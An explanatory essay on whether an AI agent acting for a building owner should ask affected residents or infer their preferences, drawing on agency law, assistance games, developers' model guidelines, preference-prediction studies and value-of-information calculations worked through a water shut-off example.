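# When an AI agent should ask affected people instead of inferring their preferences

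## The choice between asking affected people and inferring what they want

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or organisation, such as sending messages, booking appointments, changing records and placing orders. Many of these tasks also affect other people. Rescheduling a meeting changes the plans of everyone who was going to attend, and a new delivery time matters to whoever has to receive the delivery. To treat these people decently, the agent needs some idea of what they want, which it can infer from what it already knows or find out by asking them.

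An agent that infers what people want may get it wrong without anyone noticing until the harm is done. Asking takes up the time of people who never chose to deal with the agent, and an agent that asked everyone about everything would bother far more people than any human assistant could.

Four terms recur in what follows:

- A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow.
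- An affected person is someone whose interests the agent's action changes and who is not its principal in that task.
- Inference means estimating what a person wants from behaviour, records, group data or a model, without asking them.
- A query is a question that the agent puts to a person in order to learn a preference or obtain a permission.

Whether someone is an affected person or a principal depends on the task. A tenant is an affected person when her landlord's agent plans repairs, and a principal when she tells her own agent to answer the landlord. If the landlord's agent asks the landlord whether the tenants would mind, it has queried the landlord but gained only another estimate of what the tenants want. A notice on the front door informs people, and some of them may object, but it is not a query because the agent has not asked them anything.

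### A water shut-off in 40 flats

Suppose the owner of a block of 40 flats has told an AI agent to arrange pipe repairs. The water has to be off in the whole building for six hours, and the contractor offers two slots at the same price, 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. or 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. One of the repairs is to a joint behind a bathroom wall. A plumber can reach it from inside the flat or, with more work and a larger bill, from the stairwell. The agent has the residents' contact details, their past maintenance requests and hourly readings from a single water meter for the building.

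The owner hardly cares which slot the agent picks, and some residents may not care either. It may matter a great deal to others, such as a resident who washes an elderly parent every morning, one who bathes three children before bed, or one who runs a dialysis machine at home. The agent can tell from the meter readings when the building as a whole uses the most water, but not whether a particular household cannot do without it.

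The agent also needs permission to enter the flat, and a confident guess that the resident would agree may not count as permission.

### Why residents are not like the agent's user

The owner, not the residents, chose the agent, decided what it may do and can stop using it at any time. A user who tolerates an occasional bad guess has at least accepted the bad guesses along with the convenience. Residents did not agree to this when they signed their leases, quite possibly before the owner had an agent.

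A resident also usually cannot correct the agent before the harm is done. An owner who sees a draft plan for the evening slot can reject it, but a resident who never sees the plan learns about it when her tap runs dry. This also weakens inference, because corrections are one of the main ways an agent could learn that it guesses badly. Owners tend to complain to the agent about a wrong guess, while residents may say nothing or angrily phone a letting office that never passes the complaint on. Hearing no complaints from residents is therefore poor evidence that the agent guessed correctly.

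Asking also takes people's time. The owner might take a minute to tell the agent which slot she prefers, but that minute goes towards her own repair, whereas a message to every flat takes up the attention of 40 households for her project. Sending those messages takes the owner and the agent almost no effort, which is a reason to expect them to send too many.

Much of the benefit of asking may go to someone other than the person who answers. Suppose 39 households could live with either time slot for a water shutoff, and one cannot manage without water in the morning. Asking everybody helps that household a lot, and also helps the owner, who avoids an emergency in her building. The other 39 households read a message and gain almost nothing. An assistant can often decide whether to ask its user a question by considering whether answering leaves the user better off. By that test, it should not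 ask 39 of the 40 households, even though asking all of them may well be worthwhile.

So making a rule designed for users more cautious is not enough. Residents have no choice and no chance to object, which is a reason to ask them more readily than one would ask a user. But answering is a burden, and others collect much of the gain, so there is also reason to ask fewer residents or to ask them less often. The difference between residents and users can also be smaller than in this example. Residents benefit from sound pipes too, and if they owned the block together, they would instruct the agent through their association and would be principals themselves.

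### Principal, agent and third party in law

Lawyers dealt with this arrangement long before software agents existed. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American summary of the common law on the subject. Besides the principal and the agent, the Restatement recognizes third parties, meaning anyone the agent deals with while acting for the principal. The principal and agent form their relationship by agreeing that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The third party's agreement is not needed to create that relationship.

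Agency law offers guidance on incomplete instructions. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent may choose one, because its authority includes whatever it reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai treat this "implied authority" as the legal counterpart of value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act well when nobody can write down the full objective. By the same reasoning, the owner's instruction to arrange the repair would cover choosing a slot.

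Implied authority fills gaps in what the principal wants, but it doesn't cover what third parties want. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit, rather than the third party's, in everything it does within the relationship. To protect third parties, Riedl and Desai stress disclosing that a principal exists, so that the other side can decide whether to do business with her. They argue that computer science has neglected both loyalty and third parties because its standard model contains only the agent and the person who programs or uses it.

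Their setting is online commerce, where the third party is typically a seller who can refuse the deal. The comparison is limited because a resident whose water goes off has no deal to refuse, so knowing whom the agent acts for helps her less than it helps a seller. She may also never interact with the agent. "Affected person" is therefore a broader category than the Restatement's "third party", and much of the difficulty concerns the people whom the Restatement's term leaves out.

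### From one person's goals to forty

Technical research on when software should act and when it should ask first focused on a single user. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, addressed the question in an influential 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. His program LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and went ahead with scheduling when it was high.

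The cut-offs came from expected utility. Suppose the program cannot ask, *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, *B* is the gain from acting when he does, and *L* is the loss from acting when he does not. Acting is then better than doing nothing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*). If an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good, the program should be more than 90% sure before it acts. When the program can ask, there is also a middle range of probabilities in which it should do so. The same user gains from a right guess, loses from a wrong one and suffers the interruption, so the program can add these up without weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

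In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a machine share an environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ, the machine's action *a*ᴿ, and a parameter *θ* that represents what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it. Since the machine scores well only by serving a goal it does not yet know, it has a reason to watch the human and to ask questions where the game allows them. The human also has a reason to make *θ* easy to learn, for instance by demonstrating a task in a slower way that teaches the machine more.

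This result is attractive because the machine asks when it is uncertain, without needing a separate rule that tells it to. But the result does not apply to the residents, for several reasons.

- There are now at least 41 parameters, one for the owner and one for each household, even if each household speaks with one voice. Learning all of them perfectly would still leave open how to weigh a mild inconvenience to thirty households against a serious one to a single household.
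- The residents are not players. They run their taps because they want a shower, not to teach an agent about their preferences, and many of them do not know that it exists.
- There is no shared reward. The agent works for the owner, and how far it counts the residents' interests depends on what the developer and the owner have built into it or told it. An agent that gave those interests no weight would have nothing to gain by learning about them, however uncertain it was.
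- A resident who does answer has some reason to exaggerate. In the assistance game the human gains nothing by misleading a machine that maximises her own reward. A resident who slightly prefers the evening slot competes with her neighbours, and may do better if she claims to need it.

The missing shared reward seems the most basic of these. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants already has a reason to find out, but it has a reason to find out what an outsider wants only once someone has decided that the outsider counts, and by how much. For agents built on commercial models, the developers make part of that decision.

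### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about outsiders

Anthropic announced *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how the Claude models should behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, from other people. The principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and users. Claude should also weigh other people's interests, but they do not get to give it instructions.

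Claude should use good judgment about the interests and wellbeing of these others. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. When an operator's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should generally side with the operator, but not if this would significantly harm third parties.

The constitution's guidance on helpfulness discusses asking questions in relation to principals. Claude should seek clarification when it is genuinely unclear what they want, but Anthropic lists needless clarifying questions on simple agentic tasks as a sign of an overcautious model. The guidance neither requires nor forbids asking non-principals. The non-principals it describes are mostly people already in the conversation, such as the other party when Claude translates, whereas a resident is outside the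 conversation until the agent writes to her.

Replying does not make her a principal. Claude should treat instructions in an email as information and decide what to do in light of its principals' guidance. If she writes "Do it in the evening," the agent learns something about her needs but does not have to follow the instruction.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its GPT models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the text around five values, the last of which is care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An agent could do this by asking people or by thinking about them, so the value alone does not determine which the agent should do.

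Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts an OpenAI example in which inference works well. A user wants ChatGPT to write an invitation for the birthday of his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT proposes ramen and mini-golf and leaves Leo's sobriety out of the invitation. Nobody consults Leo, and asking whether he minds would itself be intrusive.

The Spec's provision on side effects is the closest to the water shut-off. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that the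 principle was previously at root level, which users and developers cannot override, whereas a user can explicitly set aside a user-level principle. He regrets the move but also passes on Claude Opus's assessment that it changes little in practice.

The ranking matters somewhat more for residents than for users. The owner is entitled to waive a default that protects only her from unwanted side effects, but she can also waive it when the side effects fall on 40 households. The Spec's other limits on harm would still apply, but many ordinary inconveniences are probably far too minor for those limits to cover.

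Mowshowitz also writes that, under the Spec, GPT should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity they might want. None of these provisions is an instruction to ask the people affected.

Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers, does have a rule that directly concerns outsiders. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that, under the version in force from 12 November 2026, customers who use Claude for decisions that affect health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services must have qualified human oversight and tell the individuals affected that AI is being used. Whether a six-hour water cut falls under "essential services" is debatable. Even if it does, an owner could meet the duty to tell people about the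 AI without learning anything about what they need.

All of these texts describe aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic admits something similar in its constitution.

### Visible effects, little recourse

How an agent treats outsiders depends on the surrounding software as well as the model's rules. The software determines when the agent pauses, who can stop it and who hears about what it did. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what the public can find out about this software. They collected 63 public items from 2020 onwards: 46 research papers and 17 others, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each item, a coder recorded whether certain functions were clearly present, partly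 visible, unclear or absent. The functions included tool use, checkpoints before consequential actions, ways to undo an action, and a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude from 63 artifacts that acknowledging third-party effects rarely led to notifying the affected people or giving them any way to identify and contest the agent's action. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 artifacts, partly visible in 15 and unclear in 18. A route to challenge was clear in 1, partial in 28, unclear in 31 and absent in 3. The one clear case was from a work on contestable AI design in general, not a description of a running agent. Checkpoints were clear in 6 artifacts and recovery in 2.

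The contrast between 30 and 1 is striking, but there are several reasons to treat it cautiously. The researchers used a purposive sample, favouring artifacts with enough detail to inspect, so the counts do not estimate how common anything is. One person did the primary coding, and no independent second coder checked the results. Notice to third parties was not a coded field, so for notice, "rarely" is the researchers' reading of the material, not a count. Most importantly, they studied documents, and a company may run a good complaints desk that its engineers never mention in a paper. The study provides evidence about what the builders of agents write down, but only indirect evidence about what happens to the people affected.

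When to ask people depends partly on whether the result can be undone. A right to challenge helps most when somebody can reverse or repair the result, as when an airline reinstates a passenger whom an agent removed from a booking. Nobody can give a household back its six hours of water. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stronger checks before actions that are harder to repair, and they want attention focused on actions that affect people other than the person who delegated them. They leave open who should do the checking. An owner who approves the plan alone may catch a wrong date or a bad price, but will miss a conflict with a resident's dialysis session unless they happen to know about it.

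## How well preferences can be inferred without asking

The agent arranging the shut-off could infer residents' preferences from their past behaviour, from people who know them, from the preferences of similar people, or from a language model prompted to answer as each resident would. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly in medicine and survey research, where they can check a prediction against the person's own answer.

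An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, the share of people who give the most common answer. If 70% of people would say yes, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. Several well-known results look weaker when compared with the base rate.

### Past behaviour

The building's single water meter cannot show which households need water at a given hour. Separate meters for each flat would not show this either, because the amount of water a household uses does not show how urgently it needs it. A household that takes three long showers might happily take them the night before, while one that uses ten litres to wash a parent may be unable to wait. Behaviour also depends on the options people had, so if no resident has ever had to choose between a morning and an evening without water, the records contain no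 examples of that choice.

The test closest to the agent's situation concerns permission to share data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues showed 203 people in the United States scenarios in which an AI assistant wanted to pass their personal data to a tool, such as a travel-booking service. Participants could agree or refuse, and chose whether the assistant should ask again next time. The researchers then combined a language model, which received each participant's earlier decisions and some facts about that person, with a recommender system, which used the decisions of similar participants. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

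Participants granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so predicting "yes" every time would have scored 69%. The predictor also granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. The test left out every decision that participants wanted the assistant to ask about again, which was more than half of their decisions. The 85.1% accuracy therefore applies only to choices that people were already willing to let the assistant make. Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy when the model was confident, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

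Without any history of a user's decisions, accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly below the score for always predicting "yes". The predictor was still somewhat useful because it correctly refused about 69% of the requests that people had refused, while always predicting "yes" would refuse none. Residents are much closer to this case than to the headline result, because the agent has never seen them make a similar decision.

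A few past choices may not help much either. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng) found that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted 53% of choices after five sample questions and 64% after ten, after which its accuracy levelled off. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) reported higher accuracy for 605 synthetic patients choosing between two donor kidneys, with 75.5% of choices predicted from one past choice and 80.0% from five. These patients' choices came from a statistical model fitted to real patients, and real people may be less consistent.

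*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models examples of a human respondent's moral choices led to little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82.4% of the other choices, or 76.1% when respondents could also express indecision. So the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. An agent that pastes a resident's maintenance history into a prompt should not assume that the history will affect the prediction.

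### People who know the person

Doctors who need to know what an unconscious patient would want usually ask a relative to answer as the patient's surrogate. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, is the source of the most often quoted figure for surrogates' accuracy, 68%. Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates predicted those choices. The review compared 19,526 paired answers across 151 scenarios.

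Surrogates' accuracy varies widely by scenario. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates were right 63% of the time overall, but between 17% and 97% of the time in individual scenarios. An agent that knew only the overall figure could not tell whether it faced a scenario where surrogates are usually right or one where they are usually wrong.

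The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had talked to them about treatment. The evidence on conversation is mixed, though. The dementia review lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked prior discussion with 29% higher accuracy, while *I Wish I Knew* cites later research on couples in which taking part in advance care planning did not predict how accurately people reported their partner's preferences.

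Surrogates' confidence may not indicate how accurate their predictions are. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and agreement had little relation to the surrogates' confidence. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Some surrogates who seem to predict badly may therefore be judging what would be good for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would choose.

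These questions are harder than when to turn the water off, and a daughter may well know that her father bathes at eight. But the agent would more likely hear from the caretaker or a neighbour, who know the residents less well than a spouse does. Their reports seem most useful for facts they have seen, such as a nurse visiting flat 12 every morning, and less useful for judging how much a resident would mind the water being off.

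### Group averages

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that predicted patients' treatment preferences without any knowledge of the individual. The rule assumed that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. Surveys suggested that most Americans have this preference. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

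The researchers suspect that relatives did better here than in the 2006 review because the comparison left out scenarios that the rule did not cover, and the remaining ones were easier. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that knowing a person leads to better predictions than knowing what most people want. However, the rule is always wrong about the same people, including everyone who would want treatment even in a permanent coma. Shalowitz and colleagues also note that the preferences of some cultural and religious groups differ systematically from those of the general population.

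*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict, from each person's characteristics, whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted these choices better than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

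In two other analyses of the same national survey, most respondents wanted resuscitation. The share was 58.6% of 1,430 respondents in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* and a weighted 65.2% of 1,469 in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*. The samples differ from the predictor's, but predicting "yes" for everyone would probably have been right around 60 to 65% of the time, so machine learning seems to have improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points.

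In the overestimation study, only 9.3% of respondents knew how rarely a 70-year-old survives resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to decline it. A predictor trained on such answers learns what people want while they are mistaken about the facts. Better prediction would not fix this, but someone who asks can supply the facts with the question.

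### Language models that simulate a person

Group averages work best for people whose preferences are not too unusual, as *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* acknowledges. To address this, the paper proposes further training a language model on one patient's writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea against critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, though they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

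Marchegiani (2026) objects that such a model would be unnecessary if a patient's messages already contain what she would want, because somebody can read them, and unhelpful if they don't, because it is unclear what the model would base its prediction on. The first point is good practical advice for the agent, which should search the maintenance requests for words like "dialysis" and "carer" before it simulates any resident.

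Survey researchers have built digital twins, which are language models that receive detailed information about one person and then answer new questions as that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) describes twins built from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. On questions from the General Social Survey, the twins matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

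The 85% figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In the first version of the paper, the twins matched about 69% of answers and people repeated about 81% of their own, and 69 divided by 81 is 0.85. Earp and colleagues describe this ratio as 85% accuracy. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025), which collected answers to over 500 questions from more than 2,000 people, reports a similar gap between raw and relative accuracy. Its twins had a raw accuracy of 71.7% and a relative accuracy of 87.7%.

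Relative accuracy is a reasonable way to compare models, since people do change their answers. But an agent that acted on these predictions would still go against the person's stated answer about three times in ten. Predictions can also be right more often than a person's own answers match. If someone says yes at random 80% of the time, her answers on two occasions will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but always predicting "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Inconsistency is also a poor excuse for missing a serious need, because a resident who runs a dialysis machine will give the same answer in two weeks.

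Neither measure shows whether a twin's answers distinguish one person from another. Suppose residents rate a morning shut-off from 1 to 5, and half choose 3 while the other half choose 4. A twin that answers 3 for everyone is off by half a point on average. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2025) measures accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the scale's range, so this twin would score 1 − 0.5/4 = 87.5% even though its answers don't show who minds the shut-off more.

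Digital twins captured little of how people differ from one another in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues compared people from the Twin-2K-500 panel with their twins and found an average correlation across people of about 0.20. This correlation is high when people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so for a typical outcome, the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

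*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person do not produce faithful individual predictions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) is more cautious about the cause, because noise in people's own answers limits the correlation any twin could reach and a different design might do better than those it evaluated. It also warns that the classic psychology tasks may have been in the underlying models' training data, so good results on those tasks may not carry over to new questions, such as a choice between two repair slots in a particular building.

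The most favourable recent result is that digital twins can be built more cheaply. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used open-weights models and data from an existing German household panel to build twins whose accuracy and rank correlation were of the same order as those of twins built from purpose-made interviews. But if the interview-based twins barely distinguish individuals, matching them is a modest achievement. A landlord's file on a tenant also contains much less information than a panel survey.

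### Calibration

An agent could act on its confident predictions and ask about the rest if its predictions are calibrated, meaning that they come true as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence would be right.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that works this way. A language model predicts a participant's answer to a survey question. If the model assigns that answer a probability above 75%, the system fills it in and marks it as the work of the participant's digital twin. Otherwise the participant answers. The participant can see the twin's answers, whereas a resident would normally never see the agent's guess about her.

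A 75% confidence threshold does little good if the model is right only half the time when it reports 90% confidence. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4's average confidence with five past choices was around 79 out of 100, and it was right 80.0% of the time. This is encouraging but doesn't establish calibration, because the averages would also match if GPT-4 reported 60 for choices it always got right and 98 for choices it often got wrong. The researchers list calibration among the things that need more work.

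A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about a minority. Suppose the agent gives each of the 40 households a 95% chance of managing without water in the morning, and 38 of them can. Its predictions are calibrated for the building as a whole. But if four households include someone who needs daily care, and both of the households that can't manage are among them, the right figure for those four was 50%. A stricter requirement, which computer scientists call multicalibration, is that predictions also be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups. It only protects groups that the agent can identify from its data, and the agent may have no record of who needs care.

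### How 95% accuracy can hide every case that matters

If the agent treats a 95% chance as a yes, it predicts that all 40 households can manage and books the morning slot. A cruder method flags any household that has previously asked for a grab rail, a wider door or an urgent hot water repair. Suppose it flags six households, including the two that cannot manage.

| | Predict that everyone can manage | Flag six households |
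|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Households in need that the method finds | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Households flagged unnecessarily | 0 | 4 |

The method with the lower accuracy is the better one here. Accuracy counts a needless flag and a missed dialysis session as one error each, and missing a need that only two households have lowers a predictor's accuracy by at most five points.

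*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 patients whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Their surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But only five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates identified just one of them. Predicting "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time.

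The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The formula is kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group chose each option. Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so *p*ₑ = 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, and kappa = (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

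Models are likely to make more errors about people with unusual needs, because such people are rare in the training data and a model fitted to minimise its average error loses little by treating them like everyone else. In Wu and colleagues' study, the model was 97.6% accurate for the best-served fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-served fifth. The worst-served users had given the model less history, and more of them were willing to share data in some areas of life but not others. For one user with an especially mixed pattern, accuracy was 49.0%. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

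### Checks before trusting a prediction

An agent can test its predictions before it relies on them. How accurate they need to be depends on how serious an error would be. Even perfect accuracy would not determine whether the agent may enter someone's flat without permission.

- Compare the predictor with the same guess for everyone. If it doesn't beat that guess, and doesn't find more of the people who would object, then the agent is using a group average and should treat it as one.
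- Count errors separately for people who would object. A test with no objectors in it gives no information about how often the agent would miss one. Even if the agent checked 40 predictions of "no objection" and found all of them correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, or about three flats in a block of this size.
- Use real answers for these tests, not the absence of complaints. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Residents can answer, so the agent could put the question to a random few and compare their answers with its predictions.
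- Remove the resident's record from the prompt, or swap it with a neighbour's, and run the prediction again. If the result stays the same, the record had no influence on it.
- Reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Critics whom Earp and colleagues discuss warn that politeness and word choice can shift a model's output, and a prediction that changes with them is too fragile to act on.
- Sort past predictions by stated confidence and check how many in each band were right, with separate counts for groups likely to have different needs. One building is too small for this, so the agent would need results from many similar jobs.
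- Work out whether the data would look any different if the need existed. If a resident did run a dialysis machine at home, would it appear anywhere in the maintenance requests or the building's meter readings? If not, the agent's 95% confidence that she can manage is only the base rate, and collecting more data of the same kind will not improve it.

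## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Whether the agent should ask depends on how accurate its prediction is, how bad a wrong guess would be, and what the agent could do differently once it had an answer. Decision theorists combine these in the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an answer rather than before it, before subtracting the time, money and effort spent on asking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) as a way to decide whether an experiment is worth running, and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Asking a resident is like running a small experiment, since it takes some time and effort and may change what the agent does next.

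### The formula, step by step

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out the calculation for an AI agent that can question its user.

1. The agent starts with a belief. *θ* stands for what the person wants or needs, and *b*(*θ*) is the probability that the agent gives to each possibility.
2. It finds the best action it could take now. If *U*(*θ*, *a*) measures how good action *a* would be when *θ* is true, the expected utility of *a* is the sum of *b*(*θ*) × *U*(*θ*, *a*) over all the possibilities. *V*(*b*) is the expected utility of the best action.
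3. It imagines each possible answer *y* to a question *q*, works out the belief *bʸ* that it would hold after hearing that answer, and finds the best action again. The value of that action is *V*(*bʸ*).
4. It weights each result by the probability *p*(*y*) of getting that answer, adds them up and subtracts the value of acting now: VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*)*V*(*bʸ*) − *V*(*b*).
5. It subtracts the cost *c* of asking, and asks only if VoI(*q*) − *c* is above zero.

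Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody in a single flat needs running water for medical care. Cutting off such a household would do harm valued at 5,000, and a temporary supply for one flat costs 100. Without asking, the agent would not provide the supply, because the expected loss from doing nothing is 1% × 5,000 = 50, which is less than 100. If it asks, it spends 100 only when the household needs the supply, so the expected loss is 1% × 100 = 1. The question is therefore worth 50 − 1 = 49, even though the agent was already 99% sure of the answer.

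Information in this sense never has a negative value if the question changes only what the agent knows, and not its options or their value, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI assistants. A question that frightens the person who receives it does not meet the condition.

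If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the value of asking is zero. Suppose the owner has already set the repair time and refuses to pay for any temporary supply. Residents' answers about their needs could not then affect the repair. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) qualifies this by stating that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's belief, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. When a resident says that the plumber may come in, the agent's belief may hardly change, but the agent now has a permission it lacked.

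The value of perfect information, meaning the whole truth about everything that matters to the decision, is an upper limit on the value of any question. An answer can at best be as useful as the whole truth, and it may be vague or mistaken. If perfect information would be worth less than the time and trouble of asking, the agent can drop the question without estimating how reliable the answers would be.

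This quantity is also called expected regret, meaning how much worse the agent should expect its chosen action to turn out than the best action in hindsight. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model when people ask each other for clarification.

### Forty flats at once

A temporary supply for the whole building costs 1,200. If each of the 40 flats independently has a 1% chance of needing water for medical care, the agent can compare its options.

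| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 × 1% × 5,000 = 2,000 |
| Hire a separate supply for every flat | 40 × 100 = 4,000 |
| Hire a supply for the building | 1,200 |
| Ask everyone, then supply the flats that need it | 40 × 1% × 100 = 40 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is the supply for the building, at an expected cost of 1,200. Full answers reduce that to 40, so asking is worth 1,160, or 29 per household. Subtracting an interruption cost of, for example, 2 per household (the next section discusses how to set it), or 80 in total, leaves a net gain of 1,080.

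The agent is 99% sure about each flat, but the chance that somebody in the 40 flats can't manage is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about one in three.

Asking is worth 1,160 only if everyone answers correctly. If one in ten households in need ticked the wrong box, the agent would miss an expected 0.04 households, at a cost of 200, and spend 36 on supplying the others. Asking would then be worth 964. If a household doesn't answer, the agent can't tell whether the household can manage or never saw the message.

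The total value for the building is less than 40 times the single-flat value of 49, or 1,960, because the agent can also hire one supply for the whole building. That option makes asking only one household worthless. Even if the household in flat 12 says it can manage, the other 39 flats still carry an expected loss of 1,950, so the agent would hire the building-wide supply anyway. The agent has to ask at least 17 households before any set of answers could make it drop that supply.

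The agents that Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built look only one question ahead and stop when no single question is worth asking. An agent that considered each household separately in this way would send no messages and spend 1,200. It should treat a message to all 40 flats as one question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one step ahead is short-sighted and leave planning further ahead to future work.

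### What a price in money leaves out

The decision to ask is not very sensitive to the 5,000 assigned in this example to cutting off a dialysis patient, which is fortunate because nobody knows the right figure. If the harm is set at *H*, doing nothing has a loss of 0.4*H*, and asking everyone is worthwhile once *H* exceeds 300. Above 3,000 the value of asking stops rising, because the supply for the building limits what the agent could lose. An agent that is unsure how to value a harm can run the calculation with a low figure and a high one, and it needs an exact figure only if the two lead to different decisions.

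A single total also doesn't show who bears each cost. The owner bears the 1,200, one patient bears the 5,000, and each neighbour bears an interruption cost of 2. The formula gives the same result for a loss of 5,000 to one person as for a loss of 125 to each of 40 people, but few people would see these as equally bad.

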